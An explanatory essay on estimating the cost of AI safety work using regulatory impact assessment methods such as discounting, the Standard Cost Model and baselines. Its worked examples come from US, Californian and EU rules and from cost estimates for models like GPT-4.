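# Measuring the cost of AI safety work with the methods of regulatory impact assessment

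## What it means to put a price on safety work

Companies that build large AI models spend part of their money, staff time and computing power on safety. They train models to refuse harmful requests, test them for dangerous abilities, and watch for misuse after release. Governments considering whether to require this work want to know what it costs, and so do the developers, who would do some of it without any rule. Estimates vary widely, from 6% of a developer's research compute (the computing power used for research) for safety to a 20% overhead for monitoring a model.

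People who quote figures for the cost of AI safety work are often measuring different things. A developer may add up the salaries of everyone on its safety team. A regulator may count only the hours that staff would spend on documents a new rule requires, while a critic of the rule counts the products that never reached the market. All of these figures can be right at once, which makes it hard to argue about them sensibly. A more useful quantity is the safety overhead, which is the extra resources a developer uses because of safety work. It is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe what the developer would have used without that work.

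Governments have decades of practice with the same difficulty. Before an agency restricts a chemical or requires a new safety feature in cars, it often has to produce a regulatory impact assessment, a structured estimate of the costs and benefits of the proposed rule and its alternatives. The compliance cost is what regulated firms spend to meet the rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls compliance costs a key component of regulatory costs in its guidance on measuring them. For AI, some of the other components may turn out to be larger than compliance costs.

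### Making a model

The first stage in building a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do, is pretraining. The developer runs a neural network over a vast body of text, code and images and adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Safety work at this stage is mostly filtering the data, for instance removing detailed material on how to make a pathogen before training. Someone has to build and run the filter, and the model may learn less legitimate biology as a result.

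Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually for a much shorter time, on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The score may come from a human rater, another model, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. Developers use both methods to make models useful and for alignment fine-tuning, which is training after pretraining that makes a model behave as its developer intends, including refusing harmful requests. A single batch of examples can teach a model both to follow instructions and to decline some of them, so there is no obvious way to divide the cost of that training between usefulness and safety.

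Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, both during training and before release. It uses compute and expert time, and it adds calendar time if the release has to wait for the results. During deployment, the developer serves the model to users, and every answer uses more compute. Safety work at this stage includes filters that screen requests and answers, software that flags suspicious patterns of use, and staff who investigate what the software flags.

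A developer pays for a pretraining filter once per model, however many people use the model. An output filter adds a small cost to every answer, so its total cost rises with use.

### From problem to comparison

Suppose a government proposes requiring outside experts to test every new frontier model before release. An analyst assessing this rule begins with the problem and why developers would not solve it on their own. US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), by an economist who was one of eight peer reviewers of a draft revision, describes the circular's requirements. One is that the analyst discuss the market failure that justifies the rule. For AI, the natural candidate is an externality, a harm to people who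 are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out. Another is asymmetric information, because a buyer cannot easily inspect how safe a model is.

Next the analyst sets out the options. The government could require tests only for the largest models, publish a voluntary standard, make developers pay for damage afterwards, or do nothing. If the analyst skips this step and compares a rule only with doing nothing, the rule can look good even when a cheaper option would have achieved nearly as much.

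The third step is the baseline, the state of affairs the analyst expects without the rule. If four developers out of five already pay for outside tests of the same quality, the rule's cost is mostly the cost to the fifth. The figure that matters is the incremental cost:

incremental cost = total cost with the measure − total cost without it

Then the analyst estimates costs. For the testing rule, these are fees, staff time, the compute that the tests use, and any delay in releasing the model. Any benefit the public would have gained from the model during the delay counts as a cost of the rule, and the reduction in risk counts as its benefit.

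To estimate the benefit, the analyst needs some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much testing would reduce either. Cordes notes that under the 2003 version of the Circular, the analysis should focus on effects on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. This doesn't suit software that people use all over the world. Some effects can't be given a money value, and Cordes wants analysts to identify and discuss the intangible ones too.

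In the last step, the analyst compares the options by subtracting costs from benefits for each one, then repeats the calculation under other assumptions. This repetition is called sensitivity analysis, and Cordes regards at least a simple version of it as a strongly recommended practice. It is probably the most informative part of the exercise for AI safety, because so few of the field's numbers are settled.

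### Whose cost it is

Three ideas from economics decide what belongs in the cost column.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If a developer runs safety tests for a week on chips it already owns, the tests cost it what the most valuable other job would have brought in that week, even though it receives no bill for using the chips.

*Private cost* is what one party bears, and *social cost* is what society as a whole gives up. When a developer holds back a model that would help doctors read scans, the developer's private cost is its lost profit, while the social cost also includes the loss to patients who would have had better diagnoses.

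A *transfer* is a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another, so it is not a cost to society as a whole. A fine that a developer pays to the treasury, for example, is a transfer.

Lost business is harder to classify. When a cautious model refuses a request and the customer takes the work to a rival, the first developer loses revenue that the rival gains. If the rival does the job equally well at the same cost, society loses almost nothing. If the customer gives up on the task or uses a worse tool, part of the loss is a cost to society. A company's estimate of what safety costs it can therefore be accurate and still overstate the social cost. The estimate can also understate the social cost, as the example of the scans shows.

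The party that pays first does not always bear the cost in the end. Cordes gives the example of a rule on carbon emissions, where producers pay to comply but may then pass the cost back to workers through lower wages or forward to consumers through higher prices. An AI developer that raises its prices to cover safety testing likewise passes the cost to its customers. Conventional analysis counts a dollar equally whoever loses it, so such shifts leave the total unchanged, but they matter a good deal to the people who end up bearing the cost.

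### Who requires an assessment

A 1993 executive order requires US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and to submit the rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB. "Economically significant" rules require the fullest analysis. OMB (2004) described these as generally those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump has since revoked Biden's order (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), restoring the $100 million threshold. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were long exempt from this review, but a presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) now requires them to submit significant rules for review before publication.

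The European Commission prepares impact assessments for proposals that it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the drafts. In the United Kingdom, departments assess larger regulatory measures under the government's Better Regulation Framework and take their methods from the Treasury's Green Book. These systems don't cover what a developer does voluntarily, so a company that wants to know its own safety overhead has to apply their methods itself.

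### Circular A-4 and the price of waiting

Costs and benefits rarely arrive together. A developer pays for safety training this year, and the harm it prevents might have happened in ten years, or in fifty. To compare them, analysts convert every amount into its present value:

PV = C / (1 + r)^t

Here C is the amount after removing inflation, t is the number of years until it falls due, and r is the discount rate. Take a payment of $100 million due in ten years. At a rate of 2% its present value is 100 / 1.02^10, or about $82 million. At 7% it is 100 / 1.07^10, or about $51 million. A measure that costs $60 million today and is certain to prevent that payment is therefore worth its cost at 2% but not at 7%. If the payment is due in fifty years instead, its present value is about $37 million at 2%, roughly eleven times the $3.4 million at 7%.

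The choice of discount rate can determine the result before anyone has looked at the rule, and US governments have changed the rate several times. According to Cordes, OMB's first guidelines used 10%, and in 1992 OMB lowered the default to 7%. Circular A-4, issued in September 2003, kept 7% and added 3%. The higher rate represents the return on the private investment that a rule displaces, and the lower one represents the rate at which households trade current consumption for later consumption. Agencies were to report their results at both rates.

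In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two discount rates with a single default of 2%. The lawyers Bergeson and Hutton described the approach as almost identical to that of 2003, with updated numbers. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), part of the companion guidance on federal programmes, starts from the yield on ten-year government bonds from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7% after inflation. OMB added 0.3 points because it preferred a different inflation index.

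Cordes, who had reviewed a draft with a rate of 1.7%, thought this too low and too precise. The period included years when central bank policy held bond yields down on purpose, and he suggested something like 3%, with 2% as a low value and 4 or 5% as a high one. He also pointed to the British government, which gets its rate from a model of economic growth, the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + ηg

In this formula ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3.5%. His case against the old rate is weaker where he converts the 7% to an absurd-looking market rate of 14%, before tax and including inflation. That conversion treats the 7% as an after-tax return. The 2003 Circular defines it as a *before-tax* return,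 so adding his 3% inflation gives only about 10%.

The revision applied to most proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, directing OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the instruction and mentions the legal objection that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act sets requirements for such guidance. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) gives 2026 as the planned date for updating the 2% rate, but the revocation ended that plan. Writing in February 2026, Cordes describes the 2003 version as the guiding document, so 3% and 7% are again the standard discount rates.

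OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance, under which OMB issued new discount rates in March 2026. Anyone looking up current rates for regulatory analysis could easily find these by mistake. They are for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and OMB (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

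The same executive order also used cost estimates to limit new regulation. Agencies must identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and the total incremental cost of new regulations, counting repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero" for fiscal year 2025, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law reports in *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule*. Under such a cap, a rule's cost can count against it even when its benefits are far larger, and an agency has a reason to report large savings from repeal. The law professor Dan Farber thinks the Environmental Protection Agency has done so. Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, called its claimed savings "a house of cards", and Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accused agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. He is a committed critic of these repeals,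 but an AI safety rule would face the same risk, because officials could count the developer's full costs without estimating the value of the harm avoided.

### An invented developer

Real developers publish too little about their spending for anyone to fill in a complete account, so the example here is a hypothetical company with a single frontier model. The model costs $1,000 million to develop, including $500 million for training compute, and the company then spends $2,000 million a year on the compute to serve it. All three figures are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates of any real company's spending.

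A percentage can mislead when it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. In this account, one per cent of training compute is $5 million, one per cent of the whole development cost is $10 million, and one per cent of a year's serving compute is $20 million. A spokesperson who said that safety adds "one per cent" could mean any of these. The last is four times the first and recurs every year the model stays in service.

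Discounting has little effect on costs due within a year. A serving bill of $2,000 million due in a year has a present value of $1,961 million at a 2% discount rate and $1,869 million at 7%, a difference of less than 5%. The company's safety spending will mostly be near-term, but some of the harm it prevents may be decades away, so a high discount rate reduces the present value of the benefits far more than that of the costs.

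## Counting compliance hours: the Standard Cost Model

The staff time spent complying with a rule is the easiest part of a developer's safety overhead to estimate. Governments have a standard method for this, and officials in the United States and Europe have applied versions of it to AI. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand and worth checking, because one widely available set of totals for California is about ten times too high.

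### The costs of a rule

The OECD counts everything attributable to a rule as a regulatory cost, whoever bears it, and sorts these costs into five groups:

- *Compliance costs* are what firms spend to follow the rule and what the government spends to run it.
- *Financial costs* are the costs of raising the capital that compliance ties up, such as interest on a loan for new equipment.
- *Indirect costs* arise when people change their behaviour, for instance when customers switch to a product they like less because the rule has made their favourite more expensive.
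- *Opportunity costs* are the returns a firm forgoes by spending on compliance.
- *Macroeconomic costs* are effects on national output and employment, which few individual rules are large enough to have.

An analyst can't simply add these costs up, because financial cost and opportunity cost are two ways of measuring the same capital, and including both would count it twice. Fees that firms pay to a regulator need similar care because they are transfers.

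Compliance costs have three parts. If a developer must send test results to a government office, the hours its staff spend writing the report are an administrative burden. If the developer must also fix what the tests revealed, the retraining is a substantive compliance cost. Substantive costs include the time a firm takes to understand a new rule, the labour and equipment it then needs, and any outside experts it hires. The salaries of the officials who read the developer's report are part of the government's cost of administration and enforcement.

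The OECD expects compliance costs to make up most of the total in most circumstances, though frontier AI may be an exception.

### How the model works

The Standard Cost Model measures the administrative burden. Many EU countries were already using their own variants when the Commission proposed a common method in October 2005, according to the European Commission's *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'* (2009). The analyst lists each piece of information that a rule obliges firms to supply and breaks the work into tasks, such as reading the guidance, collecting data, drafting a report and having a lawyer check it. She then estimates the hours for each task and multiplies:

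annual cost = hours × hourly rate × number of firms × times per year

She then adds a percentage for overhead, which has a much narrower meaning here than in "safety overhead" and covers the rent, office equipment, utilities and management time for the staff who do the work. The OECD cites an Australian manual that sets it at 50% of direct wages, with a further 16.5% for pensions, leave and payroll taxes. New Zealand's manual is stricter and includes overhead only where the rule changes it. For example, a firm of 100 people would probably need more office space if it hired fifty more, but probably not if it hired two.

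The hours can come from a survey of affected firms, from experts, or from published benchmarks, such as the standard times for common tasks in Germany's manual. They are harder to estimate accurately than the wage. The OECD thinks the number of affected firms is often an even bigger source of error, and advises analysts to give it high priority.

Firms differ in how well they handle paperwork, so the model assumes a "normally efficient business", one that does the work neither better nor worse than anyone could reasonably expect. This keeps a single inefficient firm from inflating the estimate. The assumption works well for a tax form that thousands of shops fill in every year, but it is much less reliable for a new duty on a dozen AI developers, because nobody yet knows what normal efficiency is for that work.

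Some costs occur once, such as designing a reporting system, and others recur, such as filing the reports. To combine them, British officials convert everything into a present value and divide by an annuity factor, which the OECD reproduces:

a = (1 + r)/r × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^t]

At a discount rate r of 2% over t = 10 years, a is 9.16. A one-off cost of $100,000 is therefore equivalent to about $10,900 a year for ten years.

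### What the model leaves out

The Standard Cost Model values an hour of work at what the firm pays for it. The opportunity cost is higher than that when the hour comes from one of the few engineers who can work out why a training run is failing. Hiring someone else to fill in the forms solves this only if the new hire can answer the questions on them.

The formula also assumes that regulation doesn't change the product or the market. It leaves out the cost of a model that reaches customers a month late, a feature the developer drops to avoid a reporting duty, or a start-up that never opens. Analysts can extend the multiplication to substantive costs, as in the California and EU estimates below, but they are still pricing a list of tasks. The result doesn't measure whether those tasks make anyone safer.

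### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers of the largest AI models report to it every quarter. The rule would have covered any company planning, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a set speed. The bureau would have sent each company questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of its red-team tests, which look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

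The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, and thought that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, the average would be 333 hours each. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this average with California's estimates for privacy paperwork. But 333 is the lowest average consistent with the bureau's estimates. If there were five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours each, and if there were none, the total burden would be zero rather than 5,000 hours.

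The bureau gave no dollar figure and no breakdown by task. At an assumed $150 an hour plus 25% for overhead, 5,000 hours would cost about $940,000, or $62,500 for each of fifteen companies. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the bureau that its estimate of hours was far too low. Rinehart quotes Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, who expected an annual cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company. At the same hourly cost, that would be 3,000 to 4,300 hours a year, or around two people working full-time.

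It is hard to tell which estimate is closer. The OECD warns that industry has an incentive to overestimate costs, since a government is less likely to proceed with a costly rule, and Wan's company doesn't train frontier models. But quarterly questions about security and testing could easily occupy a couple of people. Even ten times the bureau's estimate would be only $625,000 for each of the fifteen firms, or 0.06% of what the invented developer spends on making its model.

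All 5,000 hours are for reporting. The proposal asked for the results of safety tests, but the cost of running the tests is not included.

The rule never got beyond a proposal, so there will be no record of actual hours to compare with the estimate. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule on his first day in office in January 2025, which Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) said immediately halted the order's requirements for developers.

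### California's $6,768 risk assessment

California offers a more detailed example. Its privacy agency wanted businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and to complete cybersecurity audits. Businesses would also have to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, and give them a chance to opt out. Most of these businesses will never train a frontier model, but the paperwork resembles what AI safety bills would require.

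*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the proposal would have a direct cost of $3.5 billion in the first year, mostly for labour. For one firm's first risk assessment, the economists started from 120 hours of work, a figure they chose after talking to people in the industry. Rinehart quotes the three wages behind their hourly rate: $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. The simple average is $56.40, which treats each group as doing a third of the work.

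120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768

That is a wage bill with nothing added for pensions, offices or management. With the two Australian percentages it would be about $11,300.

The next term in the formula is the number of firms. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and nobody knew how many would have to do an assessment. The economists tried 25%, 50% and 100%, which gave costs of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. They used the average, $207 million. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of four depending on coverage, as the OECD's advice would suggest. For later years they assumed 15 to 30% of the first-year cost, or $31–62 million a year.

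For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. The same averaging gave a cost of $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million a year after that. They based these hours partly on their own understanding of how far the rule went beyond existing duties, so the estimate has weaker support than the 120 hours.

#### Ten years of costs

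To put the first year and the later ones together, take a first-year cost F with no discount and a recurring cost R in each of the nine years that follow. At 2%, nine yearly payments of $1 have a present value of $8.16, so:

PV = F + 8.16 × R

For risk assessments at the low end, this is 207 + 8.16 × 31, or about $460 million. The table shows the other results, along with the totals Rinehart published in March 2025 for the same official figures and 2% rate.

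| | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $207 million | $835 million |
| Each later year | $31–62 million | $125–250 million |
| Ten-year sum, no discounting | $0.49–0.77 billion | $1.96–3.09 billion |
| Present value at 2% | $0.46–0.71 billion | $1.86–2.88 billion |
| Present value at 7% | $0.41–0.61 billion | $1.65–2.46 billion |
| Total published in March 2025 | $4–7 billion | $18–28 billion |

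The published totals can't be right, because a present value can never exceed the plain sum of the same costs, and these are roughly nine times that sum. They almost exactly equal the ten-year sum multiplied by 9.16, the annuity factor from the British formula. Rinehart seems, in effect, to have counted ten years of costs in each of the ten years. His totals for the case where every covered business must comply, $8–12 billion for risk assessments, follow the same pattern and should be about $0.8–1.2 billion.

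A second check is the state's own ten-year estimate for the original package, which was $9.725 billion including cybersecurity audits. The part covering automated decisions could hardly cost $18 billion alone.

Some of his other objections don't depend on the faulty totals. He dislikes averaging the three coverage scenarios and would rather see a best guess with upper and lower bounds, which would be more informative. He also points out that small firms may have to hire outsiders, and the 120 hours would cost $17,760 for a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour. He would also prefer to assume that every covered business must comply, which is less convincing because the proposal required a risk assessment only for particular uses of data.

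CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the $3.5 billion included only wages and payments to contractors and left out how consumers and businesses would respond. This fairly describes the direct cost, but Behnke and colleagues also fed that cost into a model of the state's economy, in which investment fell by $31 billion in the first year before the trend reversed. That drop is almost nine times the direct cost, and estimating it requires many more assumptions than counting hours.

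#### The final rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency cut the rules back before adopting them. It limited the duties on automated decisions to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. It also dropped separate triggers for profiling in behavioural advertising and for using data to train such technology, and shortened the list of things a risk assessment must document. In Standard Cost Model terms, the changes reduced both the number of firms with compliance work and the hours each would spend on it.

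They also cut the ten-year cost estimate for the whole package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The calculations in the table therefore describe a version of the proposal that California didn't adopt, and the adopted rules should cost less.

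California approved the rules on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*). Businesses have had to comply with the risk-assessment rules since that day. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

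### The EU's 17%

The most quoted figure for the cost of AI regulation comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. It concerned the duties that the EU's AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the study arrived at €29,277 a year:

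| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

Dividing the total by €170,000 gives 17%. Only the documents and the information for users, about €8,000 together, are clearly administrative burden. Most of the rest is substantive compliance cost, for which a count of hours is less informative because the work depends so much on the product.

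The 17% figure is for a company that does none of the required work already. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15% of AI applications, so applying it to all European spending on AI would greatly overstate the cost. The figure expresses a yearly cost as a percentage of the cost of developing a system. If the full €29,277 recurred for five years, the total would be 86% of the development cost.

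The Commission's own impact assessment, published the same year, gave a lower estimate. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI and the cost of verifying compliance at another 2–5%, which is the source of the 6–10% totals. It allowed for work that companies would do anyway and assigned the cost of human oversight to the businesses that use the systems, not to their developers. Neither estimate is wrong, but the lower range is closer to the incremental cost for a typical developer, and the 17% is better read as a ceiling for one that starts from nothing.

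In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital law, including a delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. It estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it isn't a revised estimate of the AI Act's cost and can't meaningfully be subtracted from any total based on the 17%.

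### Why small firms pay more

A good part of compliance work takes about the same time however large the firm is. Someone has to read the rule, and it has as many pages for a company of ten as for a company of ten thousand. If a firm's compliance cost consists of a fixed amount F and an amount v for each unit it sells, its cost per unit is:

F/q + v

where q is the number of units. The first part shrinks as the firm grows.

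California's final figures show how flat these costs can be. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a small business faces ongoing costs of $16,377 a year and a typical business $20,431. Suppose the small one has sales of $2 million and the typical one $100 million. The small business then spends 0.8% of its sales on compliance and the typical business 0.02%, a fortyfold difference. (These amounts can't apply to every covered business. If all 52,326 spent $20,431 a year, the ten-year cost would be $10.7 billion, over twice the agency's total.)

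Besides the €29,277 per AI system, a company may need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for how it builds and checks its products. The 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a company with a single AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, a year's maintenance alone would equal 42% of the development cost. For a company with fifty such systems, it would be less than 1% of their combined development cost.

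Governments can reduce the burden of fixed compliance costs on small firms by exempting them or giving them more time. California lets businesses with revenue below $50 million submit their first cybersecurity audit two years later than those above $100 million. The delay spares them two years of costs, but they then face the same fixed costs as larger firms. The Commerce Department's proposal would have excluded almost all small firms, because hardly any could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting. The advantage of a threshold based on computing power rather than revenue is that a small company with a very capable model would still have to report. But the threshold needs regular updating as more companies become able to train models of that size.

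### The developer's paperwork

Suppose the invented developer's staff spend 10,000 hours a year on reports to governments, the records behind them and answers to officials' questions. At $150 an hour, with 25% for overhead:

10,000 × $150 × 1.25 = $1.875 million

This adds $1.9 million to its account. The number of hours is deliberately high, at thirty times the Commerce Department's average for fifteen companies, or roughly the work of five or six full-time employees. Under New Zealand's stricter view of overhead, a large company might add nothing for so few people, and the cost would be $1.5 million. Australia's 50% overhead rate would make it $2.25 million.

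Each of these is about 0.2% of the $1 billion the developer spends on its model. For a start-up that spends $20 million on its model, the same paperwork would cost more than 9% of that amount.

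## The baseline: what developers would have spent anyway

Hardly anyone would pay to use a model straight out of pretraining, so a developer that didn't care about safety would still fine-tune its models. Economists call this a business-as-usual cost, meaning one that a firm would bear for its own commercial reasons even without a rule. An assessment subtracts it because the rule didn't cause it. In an OECD example, a rule makes 1,000 firms report monthly instead of quarterly, at $200 a report. The firms will spend $2.4 million a year on reports, but they were already spending $800,000, so the rule costs $1.6 million a year.

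That example is easy because the four old reports would have continued unchanged. But AI developers change their methods every few months, so an analyst can't assume that today's practice would continue. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its economists, stresses that the baseline is not the world just before the rule, because much may change even without the rule.

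Baseline spending also differs between firms. Suppose a law requires ten developers to buy an outside audit for $5 million each. Six already buy one, two pay for about half as much testing, and two do nothing. The audits cost $50 million in total, but the law adds only $15 million, with $5 million coming from the two firms that did half the testing and $10 million from the two that did none. An analyst who interviewed only the six firms that already buy audits would report a cost of zero. The OECD warns about this error because firms that take part in government consultations often have the best practices. Officials who favour a rule also have a reason to believe a low estimate.

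### Would customers pay for it?

There is a short argument that most alignment fine-tuning is not a safety overhead at all:

1. Only incremental cost counts.
2. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't offend people.
3. So developers would pay for the training anyway.

The first step follows from the definition of safety overhead, but what a developer would have spent "anyway" can mean either what it would have spent without a law or what it would have spent on commercial grounds alone. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents because its founders think this is right. If a law later requires the training, the law adds nothing to the developer's costs, because the baseline for a law includes voluntary safety work. The training is still a safety overhead, because the developer would not have paid for it on commercial grounds, so the baseline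 for safety overhead leaves it out. Confusing the two baselines can make the overhead wrongly appear to be zero.

The claim about customers holds much better for some kinds of work than for others, and it is strongest for instruction-following. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Training it to answer is part of making a product. The same goes for most training against insults and slurs, since a bank doesn't want its chatbot insulting customers.

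Reducing false statements is a harder case. Customers want true answers but can reward them only when they can check them. A programmer notices when code doesn't run, but someone asking about a rare disease may not notice an invented symptom, and may even prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". EPA tells its analysts to assume that firms adopt worthwhile practices on their own unless there is evidence of something like a market failure, and it gives asymmetric information as one example. A developer would therefore pay for the accuracy that buyers notice, and the cost of any further honesty training is overhead.

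The claim mostly fails for weapons. The customer who asks how to culture a pathogen wants an answer, most other customers will never ask, and the possible victims aren't customers. Developers do have some selfish reasons to train refusals. EPA's list of reasons firms take voluntary measures includes better public relations, lower legal risk and the hope of avoiding regulation, and all of these apply to a company whose model might help a terrorist. But these reasons justify only enough training to prevent a scandal or a lawsuit, which may be much less than the risk to the public would justify.

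People make the same argument about security against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets for nothing what the developer spent hundreds of millions on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, found security measures in eight and described the weights as a strategic asset for developers. So developers would pay for a good part of security anyway. But a developer would spend no more than it stands to lose itself. If a hostile government stole the weights and used them for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on other people, and the extra security needed to keep out a government is probably the most expensive part.

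A developer that maximises profit adds training only as long as another dollar of it brings in more than a dollar of revenue. Customer demand therefore guarantees some alignment fine-tuning, but not necessarily as much as developers do.

Developers plausibly spend most of the money on instruction-following, which would make the argument right about "most", but they don't publish a breakdown that would show whether they do.

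### The Future Society's 1.34%

In late 2023, EU negotiators were still debating how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, estimated that complying with the strictest proposal, the European Parliament's Article 28b, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each model. The low figure was for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which no company had yet built, and the high figure was for one trained with 10^24. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has different rules for these models, so the estimate doesn't apply to it.

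The top figure has three parts:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | Five staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | About €92,000 per evaluation, with a 10% chance of needing a second |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | A flat sum for a model of any size |
| Total | €823,662 | |

Dividing the total compliance cost by the €60,683,754 investment in the model gives 1.36%. The published 1.34% seems to come from adding the compliance cost to the investment before dividing, which makes no practical difference.

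Several of the memo's assumptions are cautious. It uses San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones, and it adds the five staff to the testers a developer already employs. But it also assumes that a model like GPT-4 has a 75% chance of failing its first external evaluation, and the only cost of failure it includes is a second evaluation. It leaves out the cost of retraining the model to pass, which could easily be the largest cost of a safety rule.

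The percentages are low partly because they exclude existing safety training. The Future Society points out that developers already fine-tune models to filter harmful speech, because other laws require it or users want it, and counts only what Article 28b would add. This is the correct way to cost a law, but it means that 1.34% is not the full cost of making a model safe. The 17% estimate for the AI Act instead assumed a company that did none of the work already.

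The other is to charge each model the full purchase price of the hardware that trains it. This has a limited effect on the top figure, because €41.4 million of the €60.7 million is a year's pay for staff. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022 and used that amount for models of every size. A smaller company with a tenth of that payroll would have a total investment of about €23 million, and the same compliance work would be 3.5% of it. But for GPT-4, hardware makes up €413 million of the €457 million, so the percentage depends largely on how an analyst values the chips.

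### What to divide by

For GPT-4, The Future Society assumes 4.2 months of internal evaluation instead of three, which costs €507,500. With €160,939 for external evaluation and the flat €360,000, the total is about €1.03 million, or 0.22% of the investment.

When training ends, however, the developer can use the chips for the next model or to serve customers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the amortised cost, which is the value the hardware loses while a developer is using it for one model. Buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost about $800 million. The amortised cost was about $90 million for the model's whole development, including experiments, and about $40 million for the final training run, including energy.

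The table converts these at the memo's exchange rate of roughly €0.93 to the dollar. The first three rows include The Future Society's figures for staff and energy.

| Cost of GPT-4 | Amount | €1.03 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase, Cottier and colleagues' price | €784 million | 0.13% |
| Hardware purchase, The Future Society's price | €457 million | 0.22% |
| Amortised hardware, whole development | €127 million | 0.8% |
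| Amortised hardware and energy, final run only | €37 million | 2.8% |

The same million euros can thus be 0.13% or 2.8% of "the cost of GPT-4". The amortised figures are rough, since Cottier and colleagues think their estimates for individual models could be off by a factor of three or four. They also estimated staff costs, and hardware made up 47–65% of the total development cost across their four models. If the $90 million is 47–65% of the total, the million euros is 0.6–0.8% of that total, close to the figure in the third row.

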